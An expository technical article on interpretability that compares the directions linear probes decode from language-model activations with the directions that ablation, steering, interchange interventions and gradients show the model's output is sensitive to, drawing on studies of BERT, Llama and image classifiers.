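# Comparing the Directions Probes Find with the Directions a Model Is Sensitive To

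## Decodable directions and sensitive directions

A neural network processes an input in layers, and each layer passes a long list of numbers to the next. In interpretability, the field that studies what happens inside such networks, researchers often train a small separate model, called a probe, to predict a property of the input from these numbers, such as the tense of a sentence or the truth of a statement. If the probe predicts well, the numbers carry information about the property. This doesn't show whether the network uses that information, because training a probe involves only the numbers and the labels, not the network's output. To learn what affects the output, researchers have to change the numbers and observe the result. Both methods can produce a direction in the space of these lists. The two directions may differ, but because they lie in the same space, researchers can measure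 how closely they agree.

### Activations, directions and the number of a subject

Grammatical number is a convenient example because grammar fixes the right answer, and a model that reliably picks the right verb must have got the subject's number from somewhere. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) explains its experiments with the sentence "The boy that holds the keys goes to the movies". The verb has to be "goes" because "boy" is singular. The plural "keys" is closer to the verb, so a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would choose "go". *Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018) calls such a noun an attractor.

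Much of the work on this example concerns BERT, a language model that predicts hidden words in a text. Its base version has 12 layers, and each layer represents every token (a word or a piece of one) as 768 numbers. For a given layer and token position, these numbers form the activation h, a point in a space with d = 768 dimensions. A direction is a vector u of length one in that space, and the dot product u·h is the activation's component along u.

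A model may need more than one direction to represent a property. Researchers call the set of all combinations of k directions a subspace of rank k, and k can be small. Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, removed from BERT's last layer a rank-3 subspace that distinguishes kinds of verbs. The model's preference for the agreeing verb form shrank, but the total probability it gave to verbs where a verb belongs fell only from 0.54 to 0.50.

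A linear probe computes a score w·h + b, where w is its weight vector and b is a constant. For grammatical number, training adjusts w and b so that singular words get high scores and plural words get low ones. Dividing w by its length gives a direction.

A natural measure of the output is m, the log-probability of "goes" minus that of "go", which is positive when the model favors the correct verb. With the rest of the sentence held fixed, m is a function of the activation h, which the later layers determine. Its gradient, ∇m, lists the rates of change of m with respect to each of the 768 numbers in h. The product ∇m·u is the rate at which m changes as h moves along u. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe this quantity, the directional derivative, as the sensitivity of the prediction to whatever u represents.

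A gradient describes very small changes. For larger ones researchers edit the activation and let the model continue from there:

- Ablation removes the component along u, so that h becomes h − (u·h)u. If u carried the number of "boy", the later layers now have to choose a verb without it. A variant puts the average component in its place instead of zero.
- Steering adds a fixed multiple of the direction: h becomes h + αu. With the right sign and a large enough α, the model should move towards "go".
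- An interchange intervention takes a second sentence, such as "The boys that hold the keys…", with activation h′, and transplants its component: h becomes h − (u·h)u + (u·h′)u. The second sentence also supplies the prediction to test, since a model that now treats the subject as plural should prefer "go".

*Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number* (Hao and Linzen, 2023) shows how strong such an effect can be. Hao and Linzen used probes to build a number subspace, then subtracted α times the activation's component along each of its directions. Setting α = 1 ablates these components, and α = 2 reflects the activation to the opposite side, where the plural subjects lie if the original was singular. When they used eight directions and α = 5 at every token position in layer 8, BERT went from choosing correctly between "is" and "are" in 91.7% of sentences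 to choosing incorrectly in 84.6%.

### Two optimisation problems

Written as optimisations, the two searches have little in common. For a probe, one chooses w and b to minimise

average over sentences of L(w·h + b, y),

where y is the label (singular or plural) and L penalises wrong scores. For a sensitive direction, one chooses a unit vector u to maximise

average over sentences of (∇m(h)·u)².

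On a single sentence the answer to the second problem is just the gradient divided by its length.

The probe's solution depends on how the activations covary with the label and with one another. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) gives the weight of a least-squares probe along each principal component of the activations as the component's covariance with the label divided by its variance. This formula doesn't involve the layers after the probed one, so replacing them all with random weights would change every gradient but not the probe. Shuffling the labels would ruin the probe but leave the gradient of m unchanged. Some methods, of which Distributed Alignment Search is the best known, search for a direction by the result of interchanges. They need labels to define the intended output, but they also run the remaining layers to obtain the effect.

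An invented example with three coordinates shows how much the directions a probe finds can differ from those a model is sensitive to. Let y be +1 for a singular subject and −1 for a plural one. The first coordinate of the activation, h₁, equals y plus noise of variance 1. The second, h₂, equals y plus independent noise of variance 1/4, so it is a less noisy copy of y. The third, h₃, is zero on every ordinary sentence. The later layers compute m = h₁ + 5h₃.

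The best least-squares probe weights the first two coordinates in the ratio 1 to 4 because the second is the cleaner copy, and any penalty on large weights sets the third weight to zero. The gradient is (1, 0, 5), about 87° from the probe's direction. Only the first coordinate carries number to the output in this network, and neither procedure returns it. The probe's direction is 76° away from it, and the gradient is 79° away.

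Training loosely ties the two problems together. Gradient descent shapes the early layers by what helps the final prediction, so the activations must contain the information the output depends on. As Lasri and colleagues put it, a property must be extractable for a model to use it, but being extractable is not sufficient. A linear probe may also miss a property the model uses, since the later layers may extract it non-linearly.

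### Three claims to keep apart

Take a direction u at one layer and one token position. A researcher might claim any of the following about it.

- The property is decodable: a probe predicts the subject's number from the component along u, on sentences outside its training data.
- Changing this direction changes the output: ablation, steering or interchange along u shifts the choice of verb.
- The model's ordinary computation uses this direction: on unaltered text, the difference between singular and plural subjects reaches the verb at least partly through the component along u.

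The agreement experiments already include cases where a probe can decode a direction that the model is not sensitive to. Lasri and colleagues could decode number almost perfectly from the noun's activation in all of BERT's layers, but erasing it there damaged agreement only up to the eighth layer. By then the information had moved, mostly through other tokens, towards the position of the missing verb, where erasing it damaged agreement only in the last few layers. The directions that encode number also differ between nouns and verbs. Removing the directions learned on verbs from a noun's activation did not affect the model's accuracy.

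An effect on the output is weak evidence that a model ordinarily uses a direction, because such effects are easy to produce. Hao and Linzen applied their intervention to words other than nouns and verbs. BERT's perplexity on those words (a measure of how badly it predicts them) rose by a factor of 52.8 on average when they intervened along a random eight-dimensional subspace, which has no special connection to anything. It didn't change when they intervened along the number subspace. In the invented network, steering by one unit along the third coordinate shifts m by 5, more than the average gap of 2 between singular and plural sentences. But activations from ordinary sentences don't vary along that coordinate, so an interchange along it does nothing. Ferrando and colleagues warn for this reason that interventions that take activations away from their natural distribution can undermine the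 conclusions drawn from them.

The opposite error is to infer from a failed intervention that the model does not use the direction. In Hao and Linzen's experiment, altering the subject's activation alone had no effect on sentences with a second cue to the subject's number, such as "The author that admires the teachers is happy", where "admires" also shows that the author is singular. Without a second cue, the same edit in the lower layers brought accuracy close to zero. Hao and Linzen accept that their method can never prove that BERT does not use a linear encoding of a feature, because BERT might use directions that their probes missed.

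### How doubt about probe accuracy arose

According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), probing flourished between 2016 and 2019 and revealed many kinds of information in activations. Many studies reported only how accurate their probes were, but some early work also connected probes to the model's behaviour. Giulianelli and colleagues trained probes for grammatical number on an LSTM, a type of network that processes a sentence word by word. Probes on the top layer's hidden state averaged 90% accuracy for sentences where the model chose the right verb and 62% where it chose the wrong one. Using the probes to adjust the model's activations as it processed difficult sentences raised its accuracy considerably.

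The first doubt was about the probe itself, because a flexible enough probe can learn a task on its own, using the activations only to identify the word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by assigning every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag, the same in every context. A probe can learn this control task only by memorising the tags. On activations from ELMo, an LSTM-based model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the other. The probe with the hidden layer was much better at memorising but only 0.1 points better on the real task.

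Pimentel and colleagues objected in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) that these controls hardly resemble language. A word like "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the best model for the task is one that only memorises. They agreed that probing needs controls of some kind. Even a highly selective probe, though, shows only that the activations hold the property, not that the model uses it.

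Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, addressed that question by making a property useless during training. Their models learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. From a standard dataset of 392,702 training pairs, they kept the 102,452 in which both sentences had a singular subject, so the subject's number could not help predict the answer. They also trained the same models on an equally large sample of the full data, then probed both sets of models for subject number. For an LSTM that averages its hidden states, probe accuracy was 79.5% when the model had been trained on the mixed sample and 78.8% when it had been trained only on singular subjects, compared with 50% for guessing. Results for tense and object number were similar.

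Part of the explanation is that the models started with word embeddings, vectors that came from earlier training on other text. With random starting vectors, the probe's accuracy fell to 68.5% and 69.1%, which is well above chance and about the same whether or not the task could use the property. In an artificial task, Ravichander and colleagues inserted a letter at random into half of the strings, and a probe could detect that letter in the activations too, although less well in smaller networks. Training evidently does not force a network to discard information it does not need. The results show only that a probe's accuracy is much the same whether or not number is useful for the task, not that models ignore number when it is useful.

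In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested what happens when information a model encodes is removed. They trained a linear probe on BERT's activations, removed the directions it relied on, and trained another probe on what remained. They repeated this until no probe did appreciably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they had BERT predict words from the edited activations of its last layer. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

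| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Commonest label | Directions removed | Word prediction before | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe could identify where phrases begin, but BERT predicted words just as well after that information was removed. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with how much removing a property hurt word prediction (p = 0.871), though a test on six points is unlikely to detect a correlation unless it is very strong.

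The random control matters most when the method removes many dimensions. For syntactic dependency labels, it removed 738 of the 768 dimensions, and word prediction accuracy fell to 7.1%. Removing 738 random directions lowered accuracy to 12.3%, so little of the damage can count as evidence about syntax. Elazar and colleagues also caution that the procedure erases only linear information and may also remove other properties that correlate with the target. The finding about phrases holds for the last layer and for input in which BERT can see the word it has to predict. When they hid the word and removed the same information from the middle layers, prediction got worse, though only slightly for the starts of phrases.

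## How the choice of probe changes the direction found

Different ways of fitting a linear probe to the same activations and labels can produce weight vectors that point in very different directions. If a probe's direction differs from the direction a model is sensitive to, part of the difference may therefore come from the fitting method rather than the model.

### From least squares to the mean difference

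Suppose we have n activations, each with a label y, for instance 1 for a singular subject and 0 for a plural one. We subtract the averages from both the activations and the labels so that the constant b drops out. Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, and c is the vector of covariances between each coordinate and the label. The mean difference Δμ is the average activation for singular subjects minus the average for plural ones. The within-class covariance Σ_W measures how far activations spread around the average of their own class.

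- Least squares minimises the sum of (w·h − y)² over the examples. The solution is w = Σ⁻¹c.
- Ridge regression adds a penalty λ‖w‖² on large weights, which gives w = (Σ + (λ/n)I)⁻¹c, where I is the identity matrix.
- Logistic regression turns the score into a probability, p = 1/(1 + exp(−w·h − b)), and maximises the total log-probability of the correct labels. It has no closed formula and needs an iterative optimiser.
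- The Fisher discriminant maximises the squared gap between the two classes' average scores, divided by the variance of the scores within the classes. The solution is w = Σ_W⁻¹Δμ, up to scale.
- The mean difference sets w = Δμ and ignores the covariance.

In the invented network of the previous section, the mean difference weights the first two coordinates equally, because singular and plural subjects differ by the same amount on both. The Fisher discriminant divides each difference by the noise variance on that coordinate, which gives the same 1 to 4 ratio as least squares.

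The formula w = (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹Δμ gives a range of directions between the mean difference Δμ and the Fisher discriminant. When λ is very large, the covariance Σ_W has little effect and w points along Δμ. As λ shrinks, w turns towards the Fisher discriminant. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) uses this family to move gradually from a good detector to the mean difference.

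For a label with two values, varying the ridge regression penalty gives directions from the same family. The total covariance Σ equals Σ_W plus a multiple of ΔμΔμᵀ, and c is a multiple of Δμ. Multiplying any w by ΔμΔμᵀ gives a multiple of Δμ, so the extra term changes only the length of the solution. Ridge regression therefore returns (Σ_W + (λ/n)I)⁻¹Δμ up to scale. With no penalty, least squares and the Fisher discriminant give the same direction.

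A language model's activations often have more dimensions than the researcher has labelled examples, in which case Σ_W has no inverse. Sadeghi and Becker show that, as λ approaches zero, w then approaches the part of Δμ along which no training example deviates from its class average. All training examples of a class get the same score on that direction, so the classes look perfectly separate, but this direction is not the Fisher discriminant and the separation may not carry over to new text.

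Logistic regression finds the Fisher direction if both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance and data are unlimited. If a hyperplane separates the training examples perfectly, scaling up w always improves the fit. Without a penalty on the size of w, there is then no finite solution, and the direction found depends partly on the optimiser. Perfect separation is common when there are few examples. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 kinds of object on activations from ResNet50, an image classifier, with 100 images per probe. Every probe separated its training images perfectly.

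The directions at the two ends of the family can differ widely. Sadeghi and Becker compared them for truthfulness and sentiment in three language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The cosine between the probe end and the mean difference ranged from 0.25 to 0.46, which corresponds to angles of 76° to 63°. The best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, meaning that a random example with the property outscored a random example without it 96 to 98% of the time. The mean difference had an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.89.

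The best probes lay near the point where λ equals the average within-class variance per dimension. That variance is about 0.01 in Llama 3.1 and several thousand in Gemma 3, so the same raw λ can regularise heavily in one model and hardly at all in another. The directions at the two ends are sometimes close, as in ResNet50, where Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that logistic weight vectors and mean differences were surprisingly similar.

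### Weight vectors and activation patterns

A probe can give a large weight to a coordinate where the property does not appear. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, illustrate this with two channels of a brain recording. The first picks up a brain signal s together with noise ε, such as the heartbeat, so x₁ = s + ε. The second picks up only the noise, so x₂ = ε. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the best probe is w = (1, −1). The second channel contains no signal, but it gets as large a weight as the first because it is needed to cancel the noise in the first.

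To find where the signal does appear, Haufe and colleagues convert the weight vector into an activation pattern,

a = Σw / variance of w·h.

Each entry of a is the covariance between one coordinate and the probe's score, divided by the variance of the score. In the example, the score is s, and its covariance is the variance of s with x₁ and zero with x₂, so a = (1, 0). The weight vector is used to extract the signal from the recording, and the pattern a describes how the recording changes when the signal changes.

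Suppose x₁ and x₂ are the two components of a network's activation, and later layers compute an output m from them. If m = x₁, the gradient is (1, 0), which matches the pattern and lies 45° from the probe. If m = x₁ − x₂, the gradient is (1, −1), which matches the probe. Both cases have the same activations and labels, and therefore the same probe and pattern.

Ablation does distinguish the two networks. Removing the component along (1, −1) leaves ε + s/2 in both coordinates, so the network that computes x₁ − x₂ always outputs zero, while the network that reads x₁ still receives half the signal. If the component along (1, 0) is removed instead, the network that reads x₁ always outputs zero and the other outputs only noise, −ε.

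In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the uninformative channel gets an even larger weight. The class averages are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so only the first channel differs between classes. Within each class, the channels have variances of 1.02 and 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30. The Fisher discriminant is proportional to (1, 2), which gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, while the pattern is again (1, 0). The discriminant's score has a correlation of 0.92 with the label, compared with 0.83 for the first channel alone.

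With these numbers, a probe can be orthogonal to the gradient of a network that depends on the property. A network that computed m = 2x₁ − x₂ would have the gradient (2, −1), which is at 90° to the best probe. Yet its output would be 6 higher on average in one class than in the other, with a standard deviation of about 2.3 within each class. If the output is linear, m = g·h, then g·Δμ is the difference between the two classes' average outputs, so the mean difference Δμ is orthogonal to the gradient g only when those averages are equal.

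For two-class labels, the pattern of a least-squares probe is proportional to the mean difference Δμ, because the pattern is proportional to Σw = c and c is proportional to Δμ. Sadeghi and Becker derive the same result for the Fisher discriminant. A researcher who wants the pattern of either probe can therefore subtract the class averages without training a probe.

In simulations with 64 channels, Haufe and colleagues compared classifiers' weight vectors, and the patterns derived from those classifiers, with a pattern they had built into the data. The signal made up 10% of each recording, a distractor 60% and other noise 30%. Across 100 data sets, the weight vectors of an unregularised classifier had a correlation of 0.44 with the true pattern. Penalising the sum of absolute weights raised this to 0.65, and penalising the squared weights raised it to 0.76. The patterns derived from the same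 classifiers had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99.

They also warn that a penalty on w does not impose the same structure on the pattern. A probe with only a few nonzero weights may extract a signal present in many channels. If the probe extracts the signal badly, leftover noise will also appear in the pattern.

*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) uses patterns as concept activation vectors, which are directions that stand for a human concept in a network's activations. Researchers usually take these vectors from the weights of a classifier that predicts the label from the activation. The paper reverses the regression and predicts each coordinate of the activation h from the label t, which gives h_pat = covariance of h and t / variance of t. With two classes, this equals the difference between the class means.

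The pattern and the probe's weights also respond differently to a change of units. Multiplying one coordinate by 1,000 multiplies its entry in the pattern by 1,000, but divides its weight in an unregularised logistic probe by 1,000. The weight shrinks to keep the probe's score the same, while the pattern's entry grows because the pattern is a displacement in activation space.

To test probes against a known answer, Pahde and colleagues inserted artefacts such as timestamps into images and recorded how each image's activation changed. In all 13 convolutional layers of the image classifier VGG16, and on three data sets, the mean difference was closer to these changes than the weights of a support vector machine were. This is partly expected, because the recorded changes are themselves differences between activations with and without the artefact. The support vector machine was better at distinguishing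 images with the artefact from images without it.

Their experiment on model correction also involves the network's output. They fine-tuned networks with a penalty on the gradient along the concept vector, so that the networks would stop relying on the artefact. They then used an attribution method to estimate what share of a prediction came from the image region with the timestamp. In VGG16, the share fell from 62% to 26% when the penalty used the mean difference, and to between 54% and 60% with four kinds of probe weights. In two other architectures, the share hardly changed with either. In ResNet18, for instance, it fell from 30% to 28% with the mean difference and to 29% with probe weights. The mean difference was therefore a much better guide to the sensitive direction in VGG16, but it's hard to tell which was better in the other two networks.

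### Why least squares overweights quiet directions

Least squares can also give a large weight to a direction unrelated to the label if activations hardly vary along it, even when there are no distractors. The previous section gave the least-squares weight along each principal component as covariance divided by variance. Emneby and colleagues derive this formula and its ridge version as follows.

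Principal components are directions along which the activations are uncorrelated with one another, so the fit splits into a separate problem for each. Let z be the centred coordinate along one component and f the centred target. The weight w along that component minimises

sum over examples of (wz − f)² + λw².

Setting the derivative to zero and dividing by n gives

w = covariance of z and f / (variance of z + λ/n).

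If a component is unrelated to the target, their true covariance is zero, but their covariance in a sample of n examples is typically about σ_z σ_f /√n, where σ_z and σ_f are the standard deviations of the component and the target. A probe fitted without a penalty divides this covariance by σ_z², which gives the component a spurious weight of about σ_f /(σ_z √n). This weight is larger when the activations vary less along the component.

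With 8,000 examples and a target with standard deviation 1, an irrelevant component with standard deviation 0.01 will have a spurious covariance with the target of about 0.00011. Dividing by its variance of 0.0001 gives a weight of about 1.1. A component that carries the property, with covariance 0.5 and variance 4, gets a weight of 0.125. A probe with only these two weights would point about 84° away from the informative component.

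Setting λ/n = 1 reverses the order. The irrelevant component's weight becomes 0.00011/1.0001, or about 0.0001, and the informative one's becomes 0.5/5 = 0.1. The probe is now within a tenth of a degree of the informative component.

The difference in direction barely changes the scores. The irrelevant component varies by about 0.01, so with a weight of 1.1 it moves the unpenalised probe's score by only about 0.01, whereas the informative component moves it by about 0.25. Predictions depend on each weight multiplied by how much the activations vary along that component, while the angle depends on the weights alone. A probe can therefore predict well while pointing in a nearly arbitrary direction.

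With n training examples, each such component lets the probe explain about 1/n of the remaining variance by chance, so 4,096 of them fitted to 8,000 examples can explain roughly half of it. Testing the probe on new data reveals this overfitting.

Converting the weights to the pattern also undoes the inflation, because multiplying the weight by the variance recovers the covariance. In the example, the pattern's entry is about 0.0001 for the irrelevant component and 0.5 for the informative one.

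### Regression probes against interventions

Emneby and colleagues tested these predictions in two networks where they knew what a successful intervention should do. The first was a toy transformer with four layers and 64-dimensional activations, which predicts sequences generated by a random process with three hidden states. A perfect predictor must track how probable each hidden state is, given the symbols so far. These probabilities are its belief, and one can compute the correct prediction exactly from any belief.

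They fitted probes for the belief to every possible sequence of one to eight symbols, weighting each by its probability, so the data had no sampling noise. To test a probe, they moved the activation along the probe's directions until the probe gave a target belief, then compared the network's output with the correct prediction for that belief. They did this for 496 target beliefs from three starting points.

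The second network was the language model Llama-2-7B. Emneby and colleagues gave it 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19" and fitted probes to predict the person's birth year from the layer 8 activation at the last token of the name, a vector of 4,096 numbers. For pairs of people born in different decades, they performed an interchange along the probe's direction and measured how far the model's predicted decade then was from the second person's birth decade.

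In both networks, they fitted ridge probes with about a dozen values of λ and kept the probe that did best under intervention. Their reference was Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), which learns directions from the results of interchanges. Both losses in the table are mean squared errors.

| Network | Method | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Variance along direction | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
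| Toy transformer | Least squares | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 0.000000012 | 89.8° |
| Toy transformer | Ridge, λ = 0.1 | 0.0040 | 0.00195 | 5.10 | 28.9° |
| Toy transformer | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.00188 | 9.72 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge, λ = 10,000 | 0.251 | 7.07 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.689 | 6.42 | 8.28 | 0° |

A belief over three states has two degrees of freedom, so for the toy transformer each method finds a plane rather than a single direction. The table gives the larger of the two angles between two planes. DAS is not a probe, so Emneby and colleagues got its probe loss by fitting a linear readout to the subspace after DAS had found it.

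The least-squares probes have the lowest probe loss in both networks, but intervening along their directions has almost no effect. In Llama-2-7B, the intervention loss is 13.7, the same as with no intervention. The ridge probe roughly halves this loss and comes close to DAS, although it learned its direction only from labels. The intervention results were used to choose it from a dozen candidates, but selection among so few is unlikely to explain an angle of 26° to DAS in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

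The weights lie where the derivation predicts. In the toy transformer, one component with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ holds 91.5% of the least-squares probe's squared weight, and interchanging it hardly changes the output. In Llama-2-7B, the weight is spread over many components. To test whether a combination of them might still affect the output, Emneby and colleagues used DAS to search the span of the 100 components with the largest weights, which held 34.8% of the squared weight. They found no direction in that span that changed the output.

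Emneby and colleagues also measured each component's covariance with birth year in Llama-2-7B. For 3,976 of the 4,096 components, the covariance was within three standard errors of zero, as expected from sampling noise. The toy data contain no sampling noise, so the covariance along their low-variance components must have another source, which the team does not identify. In both cases, dividing by a tiny variance inflates the covariance.

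A held-out test would have exposed only one of the two misleading least-squares probes. When Emneby and colleagues fitted the probes for Llama-2-7B to 80% of the data, the least-squares probe's loss was 0.05 on those examples and 0.38 on the rest, while the ridge probe's loss rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. In the toy transformer, the least-squares probe's held-out loss was 0.00043, less than a tenth of the ridge probe's 0.0049, but the least-squares probe still had no effect on the output. A researcher who chose λ by held-out accuracy, which is common practice, would have picked the wrong probe for the toy transformer.

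As the ridge penalty λ grows without limit, the probe's weights become proportional to the covariance with the target, so a high-variance direction unrelated to the target should get no weight. In Llama-2-7B, the chosen ridge direction has little weight on the largest component, even though that component's variance is 25,570, about 6,700 times the variance along the ridge direction.

Regularisation can also be too strong. In Llama-2-7B, the angle to DAS was smallest at the chosen λ and widened at larger values. Sampling noise may again be the reason, because it affects covariances most in high-variance directions. With 8,000 examples, chance alone would produce a covariance of about 1.8 along the largest component. That is close to 1.96, the most that a direction with variance 3.83 could reach even if it predicted birth year perfectly. Very strong regularisation returns the raw covariances,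 which are also the activation pattern. The pattern is therefore exposed to noise in high-variance directions, just as least squares is exposed to noise in low-variance ones. At λ = 10,000, where λ/n is 1.25, ridge regression suppresses both kinds of noise.

This is strong evidence against interpreting the direction of an unregularised regression probe. The case for ridge regression is more limited. The theory proves only that the ridge penalty removes a defect of least squares, and the agreement with DAS was observed in just one language model and one toy network. Even DAS removes only slightly more than half of the intervention loss in Llama-2-7B. The derivation covers regression on continuous targets, while most probes in practice are logistic. Emneby and colleagues also chose λ by its effect under intervention, so their procedure requires the experiments that a probe might have been meant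 to replace.

### How a correlated property enters the probe

Regularisation can suppress accidental covariance, but it can't remove a second property that really varies with the first. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, calls such a property a nuisance. For example, restaurant reviewers who liked the service tend to have liked the food.

A probe's accuracy may not reveal that its direction mixes two features. Let T be 1 if a review praises the service and 0 if it does not, and let N be the same for the food. The score T separates reviews that praise the service from those that don't with an AUROC of 1. The score T + 0.5N does too, because every review that praises the service scores at least 1 and every other review scores at most 0.5. But if someone rewrites the sentence about the food so that it no longer praises it, only the second score changes.

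A probe for service sentiment can also pick up food sentiment if the two are correlated in the training reviews. Suppose an activation is Tu + Nv plus noise, where T is 1 for good service and 0 otherwise, N is the same for food, and u and v are orthogonal unit vectors. If T and N agree in 90% of the training reviews, the average of N is 0.9 among reviews with good service and 0.1 among the others. The mean difference is then u + 0.8v, about 39° from u. Flipping the food sentiment changes the score along this direction 0.8 times as much as flipping the service sentiment. When Klein simulated such data, this ratio was about 0.75 for the standard probes. If the network's output depends on u alone, the 39° gap comes entirely from the choice of training reviews.

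Collecting reviews in which T and N are unrelated brings the mean difference back to u. But if u and v are not orthogonal, the score u·h still changes by u·v when the food sentiment flips. In the restaurant data, the cosine between u and v was 0.65 to 0.83. In Klein's simulations with unrelated T and N, increasing this overlap raised the standard probes' sensitivity to the nuisance by more than 0.8, but changed their AUROC by at most 0.03.

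Activation patterns also pick up nuisance features that are correlated with the target. Haufe and colleagues note that if two brain processes are correlated, the pattern for one will also highlight the channels of the other. The pattern leaves out components that the probe uses only to cancel noise, but it keeps a correlated nuisance because the nuisance contributes to the difference in average activations between classes.

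A probe can evidently get most of its accuracy from correlated features alone, such as roads and vegetation in the case of cars. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained an ordinary probe for each of 148 kinds of object and collected images that the probe wrongly classified as containing the object. They used these false positives as the positive examples for a second probe, which was trained without any images of the object. On a test of the real concept, the second probes averaged 74% accuracy and the ordinary ones 81%, with 50% for guessing. The average cosine between the two weight vectors was 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the probes for "sink" and "toilet". Some of this similarity is expected, because the first probe selected the second one's training images.

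Klein measured the same problem in the language models Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B by editing texts to change only the nuisance, and used two other language models to check that each edit had changed the nuisance and left the target alone. A probe's sensitivity is the average change in its score after an edit, divided by the gap between the target's two classes. The table covers Qwen probes trained on data in which target and nuisance agreed 90% of the time, and only those statistically equivalent to the most accurate probe, to within 0.01 AUROC.

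| Target | Nuisance | Equivalent probes | Range of sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service sentiment | Food sentiment | 9 | 0.54 to 0.83 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 65 | 0.09 to 0.42 |
| Negative product review | First-person wording | 27 | 0.11 to 0.22 |
| Negative product review | Negation | 45 | 0.03 to 0.12 |

Changing a person's gender could move an occupation probe's score by anything from a tenth to two fifths of the distance between nurse and surgeon, even though the probes did not differ in accuracy. Higher accuracy did not reliably go with lower sensitivity. The rank correlation between the two ranged from −0.61 to 0.38 across settings.

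Comparing first-person wording with negation shows that the training sample can create the dependence. In natural product reviews, first-person wording is about equally common in positive and negative texts, while negation is more common in negative ones. Yet when Klein made each feature agree with sentiment in 90% of the training texts, the probes picked up first-person wording more than negation. When the target and nuisance were unrelated in the training data, the average shift mostly disappeared, though it still reached 0.28 for some probes on restaurant reviews.

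A researcher who can label the nuisance can reduce the problem with little loss of AUROC. Klein chose probes by their AUROC on examples where target and nuisance disagree. The candidates included probes fitted after removing the nuisance's mean difference from the activations. For occupation in Qwen, sensitivity fell from 0.22 to 0.03 while AUROC dropped by 0.002. For service sentiment, sensitivity fell from 0.69 to 0.34 while AUROC dropped by 0.007. The method works only for a nuisance that someone has thought of and labelled.

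## Finding sensitive directions with gradients and attribution

The direction a probe finds depends on the fitting method and the training sample. Similarly, the sensitive directions a gradient search finds depend on which output the researcher differentiates, at which token position, and on which inputs. A gradient also doesn't measure how much the activations vary along a direction, so a model can be very sensitive to a direction that contributes nothing to its output on ordinary text.

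### From many gradients to one subspace

The standard procedure for finding the unit vector u that maximises the average of (∇m·u)² has four steps:

1. Choose an output m, a layer and a token position.
2. Run the model on many inputs and compute the gradient g = ∇m for each. One backward pass gives all d entries of g.
3. Form the outer product ggᵀ for each input, a d × d matrix, and average these matrices to get C.
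4. Compute the eigenvectors of C and keep the k with the largest eigenvalues.

This works because the average of (g·u)² equals uᵀCu, which is largest when u is the leading eigenvector of C. Each further eigenvector maximises the same quantity among directions orthogonal to the earlier ones. Applied mathematicians call the subspace that the leading eigenvectors span an active subspace. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Active Subspace of Neural Networks*, contrast it with principal component analysis, which does the same calculation on the data instead of the gradients. Principal components are the directions along which the activations vary most, but a change along them does not necessarily affect the output.

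Averaging the gradients themselves would be simpler, but components with opposite signs would cancel. Suppose the gradient is (2, 1) on half of the inputs and (−2, 1) on the other half. The average gradient is (0, 1). The matrix C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its leading eigenvector is (1, 0), a direction along which the average gradient has no component. However, squaring removes the sign, so we can't use C to determine whether a step along (1, 0) raises or lowers m on a particular input.

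### Choosing the output, the position and the number of directions

The simplest choice of m is the logit of the correct answer (its score before the model converts scores to probabilities). This can be misleading, because a direction that adds the same amount to every logit would look sensitive even though it leaves all probabilities unchanged. The difference between two logits avoids this problem. It also isolates one contrast, such as singular against plural verbs, which makes it the natural choice for a comparison with a number probe. However, it doesn't measure effects on other words.

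Cui and colleagues used the training loss as m. Its gradient shrinks as the model gives the right answer more probability, so inputs where the model is unsure or wrong dominate the average. With two possible answers, the squared gradient of the loss with respect to the logit difference is (1 − p)², where p is the probability of the correct answer. An input with p = 0.5 counts as much as 2,500 inputs with p = 0.99.

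Sensitivity depends on the token position because information moves between tokens. After BERT's last layer, the activation at "boy" can no longer influence the verb, so the gradient there is zero even if a probe decodes grammatical number perfectly. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) used the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is". They took a mean-difference direction for "green" and used gradients to estimate how much adding it at each position would raise the probability of "green" as the next word. The output was most sensitive overall to changes at the final position, but the direction's estimated effect was 3.2 times larger at the earlier word "green".

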